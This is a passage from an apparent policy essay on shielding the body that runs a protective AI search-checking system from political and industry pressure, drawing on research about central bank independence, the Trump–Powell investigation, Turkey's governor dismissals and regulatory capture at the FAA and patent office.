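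But a system frozen for lack of a quorum gets worse with time. Officers may learn which wording gets a bad request approved, and the legislature may change the law on warrants. A government could also exploit the freeze by winning five votes for a harmful update and then arranging three resignations, so that no later vote could reverse it. To prevent this, the system could return to the last version that had run for at least 90 days before the quorum lapsed, keeping any later security fixes. Staff would need advance authority to make further security fixes and to pause the system if it malfunctioned.

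For a system that only checks police searches, the better default is to keep the old version for perhaps six months at most. After that, judges would have to approve each search themselves, and the delays would give the government a reason to fill the empty seats. A system that could freeze bank accounts or block military orders would need a much shorter limit, because its uncorrected mistakes could do far more damage.

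## How central banks and regulators have held up against political pressure

Removal rules, terms of office, budgets and voting thresholds give a body legal independence. Its actual independence depends on what it decides and how politicians treat its leaders, and can differ widely from its legal independence. A government may respect the statute in public but get its way through private phone calls, or it may leave a bank with a weak statute alone for decades.

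### Measuring independence

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published the standard legal index of central bank independence in 1992. They read the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989, marked each law between 0 and 1 on 16 questions, and combined the marks into one score. Limits on lending to the government make up half of the score. The rules on the governor make up a fifth, and the bank's objectives and its powers over policy make up the rest.

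Under these weights, the dismissal rule counts for 5 per cent of the total, because it is one of four equally weighted questions about the governor. A law that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83, and a law that lets the government dismiss the governor at will scores 0. A country that changed from the first rule to the second would lose 0.05 × 0.83, or about 0.04 points out of 1, so its bank would still appear well protected.

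Davide Romelli has built the most extensive current dataset on central bank independence. Romelli (2021) reports that most reforms in the four decades before the 2008 financial crisis gave central banks more independence from governments. His index is based on 42 questions, including some on the bank's finances and reporting duties. A later paper, *Trends in central bank independence*, extends it to 155 countries and a century of data, and finds that legal independence has kept rising since 2008.

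An index of statutes cannot show whether anyone obeys them. Binder (2019), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, quotes the economist James Forder's warning that a bank can be independent by statute while everyone accepts that the government will get what it wants. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of independence in behaviour.

The oldest behavioural measure is the turnover rate, the average number of new governors per year. If governors serve five years on average, the rate is 0.2. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti treated rates much above this as a warning, because the typical governor then leaves sooner than the typical government. Argentina had a rate of 0.93, so its governors lasted about 13 months on average. But a governor who does whatever the president wants may keep the job for years, and the low turnover rate will then make the bank look independent.

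To record political pressure on central banks, Carola Binder searched for mentions of it in country reports written for investors, covering 118 banks from 2010 to early 2019. Her summary on Econbrowser, *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, shows at least one report of pressure for 39 per cent of the banks. The share of banks with reported pressure was just over 5 per cent in an average quarter and reached 14 per cent in the first quarter of 2019. In more than nine cases out of ten, the politicians wanted easier monetary policy, which usually means lower interest rates.

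Binder found no correlation between political pressure and legal indexes of central bank independence. Strong statutes may not deter politicians, or politicians may not need to publicly pressure a bank that already obeys them, in which case banks with weak statutes would show little pressure. Her data can't fully separate these explanations because they come from investors' reports, which don't capture private phone calls. Who governs seems to matter more than the statute. In *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024), she reports that pressure was about twice as common under populist leaders, although that comparison covers only 32 central banks.

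Central bankers themselves report less pressure. Central Banking's *Some central banks report pressure to change monetary policy* describes a 2025 survey in which about 15 per cent of responding banks mentioned pressure over monetary policy or other concerns about their independence. This figure may understate the problem, because a bank that has given in to pressure has little reason to report it.

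### Does legal independence lower inflation?

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and their economies grew no more slowly. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti also linked legal independence to lower inflation in rich countries. In developing countries, they found that inflation was predicted by how often central bank governors were replaced, not by the banks' legal independence.

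Later studies with more data disagree with each other. Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks studied 78 countries from 1973 to 2008 and found that legal independence restrained money supply growth in democracies, where an opposition and a free press can expose interference. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez found lower inflation under more independent central banks in 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013. But Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan, who allowed the effect to differ from country to country, found no general relationship in a sample of more than 100 countries. Pohoață and colleagues cite Klomp and de Haan in arguing that independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable prices.

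Even a solid correlation between central bank independence and low inflation would not show that independence lowers inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation get both low inflation and an independent bank, and that a statute granting independence achieves little on its own. A link between governor turnover and inflation doesn't prove that dismissals cause inflation either, since some governors leave because inflation is high. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan studied governors' terms in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation, elections and political instability all made a governor more likely to lose the job.

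In 2008, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson offered an explanation for the mixed results. They compared inflation before and after countries reformed their central banks, and sorted the countries by how tightly legislatures, courts and other institutions constrained the head of government. Inflation fell most in countries with moderate constraints. Countries with strong constraints already had reasonably good policy, so they had little to gain from reform, while rulers under weak constraints signed the reform and ignored it. The researchers also found signs of a "seesaw" effect, in which governments that had lost control of the money supply pursued the same political ends by spending more.

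The sorting makes the study more persuasive than a simple correlation, because public dislike of inflation would not obviously produce the largest effect in the middle. But countries choose when to reform, and many did so just as they were adopting other policies against inflation.

### Nixon, Burns and the presidents' diaries

Studying a single country avoids some of these problems. The removal rule for Federal Reserve governors has barely changed since 1935, so it cannot explain differences between presidents.

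In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) went through the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Nearly all were with the chair, and they averaged 53 minutes. Richard Nixon had 160, while Bill Clinton, who served longer, had six.

A president may meet with the Fed chair to get advice during a recession, so a meeting does not necessarily involve pressure. Drechsel therefore used an episode in which historians know the president's motive well. Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election and pressed Arthur Burns, a friend he had appointed Fed chair. They were in contact 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971, and Burns reportedly gave in.

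Drechsel modeled the number of contacts together with interest rates, prices and other economic data, predicting each variable from the past values of all of them. He counted a quarter's unexplained movements as political pressure if contacts and prices rose while interest rates fell. He also required pressure to be the main reason for the jump in contacts in late 1971.

Drechsel estimates that ten extra contacts in a quarter cut interest rates by a percentage point at first and left prices about 4 per cent higher after several years. Half of Nixon's pressure, kept up for six months, would be about 17 extra contacts. Scaling up the 4 per cent gives a price rise of roughly 7 per cent, which matches Drechsel's own figure for a decade. He found little sign that the pressure raised output or lowered unemployment.

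The method assumes the direction of the first price movement, so only the size and duration of the later rise are findings. The assumption about late 1971 can also be challenged, because Nixon had ended the dollar's link to gold that August. Drechsel checked this by estimating a general inflationary shock for 1971 without the diary data, and the price rise soon faded. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the bank in the 1960s gave similar results to the original estimates. The estimates are much less certain for other decades, and the diaries leave out pressure that presidents applied through aides or the press.

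Arthur Burns chaired the Federal Reserve for eight years, so a measure based on turnover would not show political pressure during his tenure. Indexes of legal independence would not show it either. In a 1979 lecture, Burns said that the Federal Reserve had the power to stop the inflation but had been caught up in the political currents of the time.

### Regulators

There is less evidence on regulators than on central banks, because regulators have no common outcome like inflation to compare. Researchers have had to use surveys, careers and party ties to judge how independent regulators actually are.

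Martino Maggetti (2007) compared 16 regulatory agencies in western Europe, using a method that looks for combinations of conditions. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. An agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators and the number of political actors who would have to agree to change its powers also mattered. With only 16 cases, misjudging one or two agencies could change the result.

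Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013) used a larger sample and a measure that depends less on opinion. They looked at how often agency heads left soon after a change of government, and concluded that stronger legal protection did make agencies more independent in practice.

Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) studied the party ties of more than 700 senior appointees at over 100 agencies in 16 western European countries between 1996 and 2013. The more legal independence an agency had, the more likely its appointees were to have ties to a governing party. A government has more reason to choose a loyal agency head if it can't dismiss or instruct that person later.

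This finding complicates Hanretty and Koop's, because a party loyalist who stays on after the party loses power counts as independent by their measure. The holdovers in Hungary and Poland would have counted as independent too. Legal protection probably does free officials from the government of the day, but it also makes the appointment more valuable, so part of the political contest shifts to who gets appointed.

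### Turkey

Turkey gave its central bank strong legal independence in 2001, after a financial crisis. In July 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, a decree removed the governor's five-year term from the central bank law. A separate decree on senior public appointments let the president alone appoint and dismiss the governor. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, then dismissed three governors in less than two years.

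| Governor | Dismissed | Interest rate at dismissal | Latest annual inflation | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | July 2019 | 24% | 15.7% | Successor cut the rate to 8.25% by May 2020 |
| Murat Uysal | November 2020 | 10.25% | 11.9% | Successor raised the rate to 19% by March 2021 |
| Naci Ağbal | March 2021 | 19% | 15.6% | Successor cut the rate to 14% by December 2021 |

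Ağbal raised interest rates by two percentage points, and Erdoğan dismissed him two days later. Official inflation reached 36 per cent by the end of 2021 and 85.5 per cent in October 2022. Energy prices were rising everywhere, but they explain only a small part of Turkey's inflation, since inflation in the euro area peaked at 10.6 per cent that month. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan allowed a new governor to raise interest rates, which reached 50 per cent the following year. Inflation was still above 30 per cent in autumn 2025.

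In *Central bank independence under pressure*, Olszyna-Marzys (2025), an economist at the Swiss bank J. Safra Sarasin, calls Turkey a "textbook example" because it scores well on formal independence. Its score is high partly because the standard index gives little weight to the questions that the 2018 changes affected, and because one of the two decrees was outside the central bank law.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

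President Donald Trump also wanted lower interest rates. While his attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook was before the Supreme Court, prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. In January 2026 they served two subpoenas on the Federal Reserve's board. One demanded records on the renovation of its headquarters, whose cost had risen from $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion. The other concerned Powell's brief remarks to a Senate committee about the project.

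The board asked a court to cancel the subpoenas, and Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did so in March. His opinion, *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, applies a test that most federal appeals courts use, which is whether a subpoena's "sole or dominant purpose" is improper. He pointed to at least 100 statements in which Trump or his deputies had attacked Powell or pressed him to cut rates. He wrote that the government had offered no evidence of any crime "other than displeasing the President".

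Boasberg relied partly on the removal rule. He cited it to show that the president's appointees may not interfere with monetary policy, and argued that an official may not do indirectly what the law forbids him to do directly. This argument would be much weaker for most other US agencies, whose leaders have had no removal protection since *Slaughter*. Those agencies would have to rely mainly on the separate rule against harassment.

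Boasberg refused on 3 April to reconsider his decision to quash the subpoenas, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In Re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. JURIST's *US federal judge will not reconsider quashed subpoenas* quotes his finding that prosecutors had a "total lack of a good-faith basis to suspect a crime".

Pressure from a senator ended the investigation. Trump had nominated Kevin Warsh, a former governor, to succeed Powell as chair in May. Thom Tillis, a Republican who was not seeking re-election, refused to vote for Warsh until the Justice Department dropped the case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Republicans held the banking committee by 13 seats to 11, so his defection would have produced a tie and stalled the nomination. Semafor's *Department of Justice drops criminal probe into Fed Chair Powell* reports that other Republican senators were also telling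 Trump they wanted the investigation over. The chief prosecutor in Washington, Jeanine Pirro, closed it on 24 April. The Associated Press' *Sen. Thom Tillis says he’s ready to move ahead with confirming Warsh* (2026) reports that Tillis dropped his opposition two days later. He said that some prosecutors had seen the case as "a lever to have Mr. Powell leave early".

Pirro had left open the possibility of restarting the case. In the autumn the Federal Reserve's inspector general reported finding no criminal misconduct, and on 2 October the Justice Department said it would not reopen the investigation, according to Reuters' *DOJ will not reopen criminal probe into Fed’s Powell, spokesperson says* (2026). That week Trump had called on Powell, who was still a governor, to resign or face prosecution, the financial news site Wallstreetcn reported (杨, *美国司法部长：不会重启对鲍威尔的刑事调查*).

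Warsh took office as Federal Reserve chair on 22 May, according to The Regulatory Review's *A New Era at the Federal Reserve?*. Trump had vowed that nobody who disagreed with him would ever be chair, and on the day of Warsh's confirmation hearing he said he would be disappointed if Warsh did not cut rates immediately. But on 16 September the rate-setting committee, with Warsh in the chair, voted unanimously to raise its target by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 per cent, the first rise since 2023. Trump had threatened to cut off trade with many countries unless rates came down, according to *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* (Irwin, 2026). Asked about the threat, Warsh said that independence is "a two-way street" and that the bank stays out of trade policy.

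Trump criticised the rate rise but did not fault Warsh (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump backs Fed’s Warsh following rate hike*). According to Rugaber, Trump and some of his advisers blamed the wider committee. The twelve-person vote gave Warsh, who wanted to keep the president's goodwill, some protection from blame, and it let Trump avoid attacking his own appointee.

The vote is good evidence that Trump could not dictate interest rates in September 2026, but weaker evidence that the pressure had no effect. Inflation, by the committee's preferred measure, was 3.3 per cent and had been above the 2 per cent target for nearly six years, yet the committee had cut rates as recently as December 2025. Pressure might have made it raise rates later or by less, and nobody can observe the rate it would have chosen without it.

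### Why the rules held in one country and failed in the other

Erdoğan and Trump both wanted lower interest rates, and both Turkey and the United States had laws meant to stop presidents from dictating them. Erdoğan could change the law by decree and dismiss a central bank governor overnight, while Trump needed the cooperation of judges and senators, some of whom refused.

Philip Keefer and David Stasavage explained in 2003 why this matters. They use the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy. Suppose a central bank sets its interest rate at 4 per cent and the president would prefer 2. If the president alone can overrule the bank, the rate becomes 2. If a Senate majority must also agree, and its ideal rate is 3.5, it will reject 2 because 4 is closer to its ideal. It would accept only a rate between 3 and 4 per cent. If the Senate's ideal is 4 or above,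 it will accept no cut at all.

Keefer and Stasavage tested this with data on dozens of countries from 1975 to 1994. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation only where there were several veto players, and it worked better the more those players disagreed. This finding is the best available answer to McCallum's objection that delegation can always be undone. It also fits Acemoglu's result for countries with weak constraints, but it fits his result for countries with strong constraints less well.

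A veto is useful only if its holder is willing to use it. Tillis had influence because the committee was almost evenly split, Trump needed its vote on Warsh, and Tillis did not face another election. If Powell's term had ended a year later, or if Republicans had held two more seats, the investigation might have lasted much longer.

Courts protected the Federal Reserve because they acted while Powell and Cook were still in office. Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled the 2018 changes to the governor's tenure only in 2024, five years after Çetinkaya left office. Judge Boasberg also had unusually good evidence, because Trump had posted much of it on social media. A government that kept its motives private would be harder to stop in court.

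Some protection comes from custom rather than statute. Adrian Vermeule, a legal scholar, pointed out in *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013) that the law creating the Securities and Exchange Commission does not limit the president's power to dismiss its members, but that presidents, members of Congress and judges behaved for decades as though it did. He called this a convention, an unwritten rule that politicians follow because they expect to suffer politically for breaking it. Clinton's six contacts with the Federal Reserve in eight years probably reflect a similar convention.

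Conventions can disappear faster than statutes. Political scientists Cristina Bodea and Ana Carolina Garriga write in The Conversation's *Central banks face threats to their independence and that isn’t good news* that politicians can reverse independence either by changing laws or by abandoning established practices. When Trump dismissed Democrats from boards without statutory protection in 2025, he was evidently willing to accept the political consequences.

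Political pressure on a central bank can raise the government's borrowing costs within hours. If investors expect a government to force interest rates down, they expect more inflation and demand higher returns on long-term loans. On 21 April 2025, after several days of Trump's attacks on Powell, US share prices fell by about 2.4 per cent, the dollar weakened and long-term interest rates rose. Trade policy was also unsettling investors. The next day, Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell.

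The lira fell by as much as 15 per cent on the first day of trading after Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal, but the new governor still cut rates later that year. Markets also do not always react. When Trump announced in August 2025 that he was firing Cook, prices moved very little, perhaps because investors expected the courts to keep her in office. If so, market discipline is weakest when investors trust the other safeguards, and it may come only after those safeguards have failed.

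### Carry-over to an operating body

Political interference with a central bank can raise mortgage rates, but interference with an operating body has no such effect on markets. If a minister secretly adds the "national security" exemption to the police search system, the harm falls on a few journalists and opponents of the government, who may never learn that the police have read their phone records. The minister also benefits immediately, whereas a president who forces interest rates down may only get inflation.

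The nearest existing substitute is a foreign government's power to withhold something valuable, but this penalty is slow and easy to avoid because it depends on a new political decision abroad. The European Union lets companies send personal data freely to countries that protect it adequately. Its 2023 arrangement with the United States relied partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US surveillance. Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum, but the data transfers continued. That September an EU court upheld the arrangement, judging it on the facts as they stood in 2023.

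A domestic penalty could be more automatic. The statute could require judges to reject evidence from searches made while the system was failing its outside tests. Police chiefs and prosecutors would then lose cases whenever someone weakened the system, so they would have a reason to object. This would not deter a government that wanted to spy on its opponents without taking them to court.

Access to the courts is the support that a legislature can most easily provide. The Federal Reserve's board could fight the subpoenas because it had its own lawyers and the government did not dispute its right to bring the challenge. An operating body's statute would need to give it its own lawyers and the right to bring such challenges. The statute would also need to clearly forbid ministers to influence the body's decisions on updates, since Boasberg started from a similar prohibition in his reasoning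 about indirect pressure.

Whether several veto players protect the body depends mostly on the country. In a parliamentary system where one party controls the only chamber that can block legislation, a prime minister may be able to rewrite the statute in a week. The legislature could require the consent of the opposition or a second chamber for any change, but in many countries an ordinary majority could repeal that requirement too. Only a constitutional rule would reliably prevent that repeal.

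The body would have no conventions to protect it at first. Presidents left the Federal Reserve alone in the 1990s partly because an earlier generation had seen the results of interfering, and nobody has comparable experience of a protective AI system. The body could help a convention form by keeping a public register of every contact between the government and its staff, including engineers, with each entry published within a month of the contact. Drechsel could study presidential pressure on the Fed only because archivists keep the presidents' diaries. A register would miss private calls, but failing to register a call would itself be a breach that a journalist or court could recognise.

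If Acemoglu's findings apply here, a statute would do the most good in countries with moderate checks on the executive. In countries with weak checks, where citizens most need protection from unlawful searches, a government could ignore the statute, much as Erdoğan got around the 2001 law. The statute could also produce a seesaw effect. Police who could no longer search phone records without a warrant might buy much of the same information from a data broker, bypassing the system and its board. The statute would therefore have to cover purchased data as well as direct searches. Where courts and legislatures are weak, the body would also need technical safeguards that delay or block a harmful update even when nobody enforces the law.

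## How regulators have held up against industry pressure

An agency that is well protected from politicians can still give way to the industry it regulates. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates dangerous consumer goods, is a common example. From its creation in 1972, its members served seven-year terms and could be removed only for cause. Yet its staff fell from nearly 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007, and in 1981 Congress told it to rely on manufacturers' voluntary standards wherever those were adequate. Because Congress controlled the commission's budget and powers, manufacturers could seek to weaken it without getting any of its members dismissed.

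### Routes to capture

An industry can win over a regulator through the prospect of future jobs for its staff, its need for information, the politicians who oversee it, or a shared outlook. Bagley (2010) stresses in *Agency Hygiene* that most of this can happen while officials act in good faith.

An engineer who reviews updates to the police search system may hope to work for the developer that submits them. The developer doesn't have to offer her anything, as long as she knows it is hiring. She may also have to rely on the developer's own test results because she lacks the computers or knowledge to produce better ones. If she is strict anyway, the developer can ask friendly legislators to cut the operating body's budget. Bagley notes that an agency may sensibly avoid a controversial problem because angering powerful senators would endanger its other work.

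Industry influence is harder to see when regulators come to share the industry's outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak describes regulators who spend so much time with an industry that they sincerely come to believe its agenda serves the public. An engineer who operates a protective AI system might likewise start to think of a refused search as a product defect, as the developer's sales staff do.

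Protecting regulators from politicians does little to protect them from industry pressure. A for-cause rule stops a minister from firing an engineer without cause, but it doesn't raise her pay to match a developer's offer or give her an independent set of tests. Lobbyists can still influence the legislators who set the agency's budget. Secure tenure also gives officials more time to come to share the industry's outlook.

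Insulating a regulator from politicians can also remove a check on industry influence. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on US mine safety. It found that political appointees measurably changed how the regulator behaved, beyond the industry's influence, and that enforcement became tougher after well-publicised disasters. A politician who fears bad publicity over miners' deaths can push complacent inspectors to act, and insulation would weaken that pressure. But politicians sometimes take the industry's side. Christopher Carrigan found that some of the pressure to favour oil companies at the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator at the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, came from voters and legislators.

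### Designing against capture

Rachel Barkow, a law professor, argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that fear of capture is often the reason for making an agency independent, and that lawyers had neglected capture while they debated presidential control. Regulated firms are richer and better organised than the public, so she looked for features that would even out the pressure on agencies. Gillian Metzger's review for the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell lists several, including guaranteed funding, required expertise, limits on officials' later jobs, ties to other agencies and the states, and the power to publish information. Barkow thought removal protection and multimember boards helped but were often not enough.

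A second Jotwell review describes how she contrasted the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had only the traditional protections, with the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had several of the others. The bureau's guaranteed funding later failed when its own director refused to ask for the money, and in May 2025 Trump dismissed three of the safety commission's members. One of them wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Stripping Agency Independence Has Condemned Americans to Death* (2026) that they had refused to force out expert staff or stop making consumer rules, and had just advanced a rule on battery fires. By March 2026 the commission had one member left.

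That account comes from someone with a grievance, but it complicates the commission's reputation as a body that removal protection had failed to help. In its last years, the protection let members resist a government that wanted less regulation. In The Regulatory Review's *Independent Regulation of Consumer Product Safety* (2026), another of the three, a former chair, called independence crucial to the agency's mission. Removal protection seems useful against an industry whose allies hold the presidency, but much less useful when the industry works through Congress or the agency's own staff.

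### Telling capture from ordinary influence

A regulator's decision almost always benefits someone, so capture is easy to allege but hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the consistent diversion of regulation from the public interest towards an industry's interests, through the industry's intent and action. To prove it, a researcher has to set out a view of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry's deliberate actions were enough to have plausibly caused part of the move.

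Many famous cases fail this test. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band. This spared existing stations from new competitors, and later writers called it capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that broadcasters had applied improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the refusal, because it kept costs down and reception clear.

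Bagley thinks the hardest part of showing that an industry has captured an agency is establishing what the agency would have done without the pressure. His example is the US pipeline safety agency, which auditors had criticised for years before a gas explosion killed people in California in 2010. The industry may have captured the agency, or the agency may have lacked staff or legal powers, or relied on state agencies that were themselves captured. He proposes a permanent office to investigate such cases, because congressional auditors answer to the legislators whom industries lobby, and inspectors general mostly look for fraud and waste.

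Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture, which makes regulation less useful, from strong capture, which makes it worse than nothing. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and C the loss from capture. In a simplified version of their model, capture is weak while

B − K − C > 0

and strong once the sum falls below zero. Suppose that the police search system prevents harm worth 10 units a year and costs 4 in money and delays. If a data broker obtains a loophole that does 3 units of harm, the system is still worth keeping. A loophole that does 7 units of harm would justify scrapping or replacing it.

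Some researchers suspect that strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulator at all, is rare among US regulators. It could be more common among protective AI systems, because a captured system can do harm of its own. A lazy product regulator leaves shoppers roughly where they would be without one, whereas a captured search system could make unlawful searches look officially approved, and judges might then stop questioning them.

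### What examiners do for their next employer

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) makes the comparison of federal and state bank examiners mentioned earlier. Under a 1994 law, the two take turns examining each bank every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size. Banks therefore cannot choose their examiner, and neither group should systematically examine less healthy banks. The examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades, and 69 per cent of those to a rating of 3 or worse. The gap was widest in the scores for management, which leave the most room for judgement.

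Agarwal's team then examined why some states were more lenient. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones grew by about half. States that spent more of their budget on training had a smaller gap. The researchers also tested for the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and industry, by using online CVs to estimate how many of each state's examiners later found jobs in finance. Leniency was greater where fewer examiners moved, the opposite of what one would predict if hope of such jobs made examiners soft. The 2013 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* dropped capture from the explanations listed in the 2012 version.

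This comparison between states cannot show whether a bank examiner favours the bank that later hires her. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, tested for such favouritism at the US patent office. Within each technical specialty, the office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random. Supervisors seldom check examiners' decisions closely, and many examiners leave for the law firms that file the applications. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

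Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to their future employers. Examiners might approve a firm's applications and later join it because they like the firm, so the researchers also looked for favouritism towards firms that might have hired an examiner but did not. Examiners granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left the patent office also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed did not. Patents granted to future employers drew 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners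 had approved weaker applications.

The prospect of a job in the private sector does not seem to make securities lawyers more lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had tended to be tougher, by measures such as the damages collected and whether the case named the chief executive. The researchers could not rule out that some of the lawyers had done favours. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more bank regulators left for the private sector during booms and when enforcement was intense. The link with enforcement fits the idea that firms hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules better than the idea that they hire them in return for favours.

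Both patterns make sense given what the next employer wants and can observe. A firm that defends clients against the SEC needs a skilled litigator, and it can judge a government lawyer's skill from public court cases. A firm that files patents gains from each grant, and hardly anyone else monitors those grants.

Christopher Adolph's book *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013) applies the same reasoning to dozens of central banks. Policymakers who came from private finance tended to deliver lower inflation than those who had made their careers in government. Adolph attributes this partly to what each group had learned and partly to where its members hoped to work next, since financial firms generally dislike inflation. Few people call this capture, because low inflation is also part of central banks' legal mandate. But a legally independent central bank can still lean towards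 the sector that supplies its staff, and governments can influence policy by appointing people with particular career backgrounds.

### Boeing's engineers and the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new aircraft design, and it has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do part of the work. It used to appoint these employees itself, and they reported to it. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers. Eventually about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, while the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

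For the 737 Max, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing made that software more powerful during development. An international panel concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess it independently. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result. They did not tell the agency, and no rule required them to. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

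Stronger job security for the FAA's leaders would not have helped its engineers learn what the software did. The agency also could not easily have done all the work itself. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress had encouraged delegation for years, with the industry's support, so the case involves some lobbying as well as dependence.

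Some employees of aircraft manufacturers act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve each of these employees and banned interference with them. In February 2024 an expert panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against them less likely, but that managers could still punish them through their pay and their place on layoff lists.

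### The record of the remedies

Cooling-off periods bar officials from certain jobs for a time after they leave. Asaf Eckstein and two students traced the careers of 6,430 directors and executives at the largest US companies (*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Of the 495 who had come from government, more than a third had moved within two years of leaving, and the gaps were especially short for people from Congress and the Federal Reserve. An article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business cites a count of 789 notices over five years in which former SEC staff disclosed plans to represent companies before the agency, some within days of leaving.

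Marc Law and Cheryl Long found in 2011 that US states with stricter bans on regulators taking industry jobs had utility commissioners with less expertise and shorter service, although fewer of them went on to private-sector jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against reading their own results as a case for bans. They say bans could deter talented recruits, and the prospect of a good job may make examiners work harder.

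Higher pay reduces the temptation and helps an agency keep its staff. US bank regulators have been able to pay more than the general federal scale since 1989, but Lucca and colleagues found that these agencies still had trouble retaining people. The patent office offers bonuses for output, but these seldom exceed 10 per cent of base pay, which is too little to compete with law firm pay.

Rotation has a mixed record. The 1994 law replaced yearly examinations involving both federal and state examiners with examinations that alternated between the two, and ratings became more lenient than at similar banks whose supervision had not changed. An agency can also rotate individual examiners between banks so that nobody gets too close to one firm, but it then loses the knowledge each examiner has built up. In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began alternating weeks in issuing final safety certificates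 for some new aircraft. Agarwal's results are a reason to check whether more problems turn up in the FAA's weeks.

An agency with its own researchers can check what an industry tells it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three US health and food agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers, and found that the three had more in-house scientific expertise and more independence from industry. With so few agencies, it is hard to know whether the expertise led to the independence or the reverse. Outside academics are a cheaper source of advice, but the economist Luigi Zingales warns that industries can win over whole professions too.

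Public advocates have little power but a better record than one might expect. Many US states pay an advocate to argue for consumers when electricity companies ask to raise their prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators in such states allowed the companies lower returns. According to Moss and Carpenter, Daniel Schwarcz found that consumer representatives work best when they have a single purpose, expertise and public legitimacy.

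Resident examiners work full-time inside the banks they supervise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's traders in London lost about $6.2 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the traders' unit had breached its risk limits more than 300 times in four months without the examiners investigating, and that they had failed to notice when some routine reports stopped arriving.

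Regulators who work closely with a firm can also come to defer to it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review it, and one employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. Carmen Segarra, whom the bank placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011, said the bank fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The bank denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

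Still, intense supervision seems useful. A 2020 study by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared similar banks, some of which received more of the examiners' time because they were among the largest in their district. The more closely supervised banks held safer loans and were no less profitable. The failures at JPMorgan and in New York are therefore better arguments for changing who examiners answer to, and how often they rotate between banks, than for keeping them out of banks' offices.

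### Carry-over to an operating body

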